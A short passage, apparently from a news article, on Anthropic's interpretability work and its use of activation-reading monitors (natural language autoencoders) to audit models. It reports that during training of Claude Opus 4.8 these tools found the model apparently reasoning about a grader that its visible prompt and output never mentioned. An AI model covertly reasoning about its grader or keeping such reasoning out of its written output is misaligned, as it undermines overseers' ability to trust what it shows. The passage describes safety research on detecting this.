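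Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can have an effect within 18 months. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders to audit models before release. Bazzani and Mossing report that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the autoencoders helped researchers find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.
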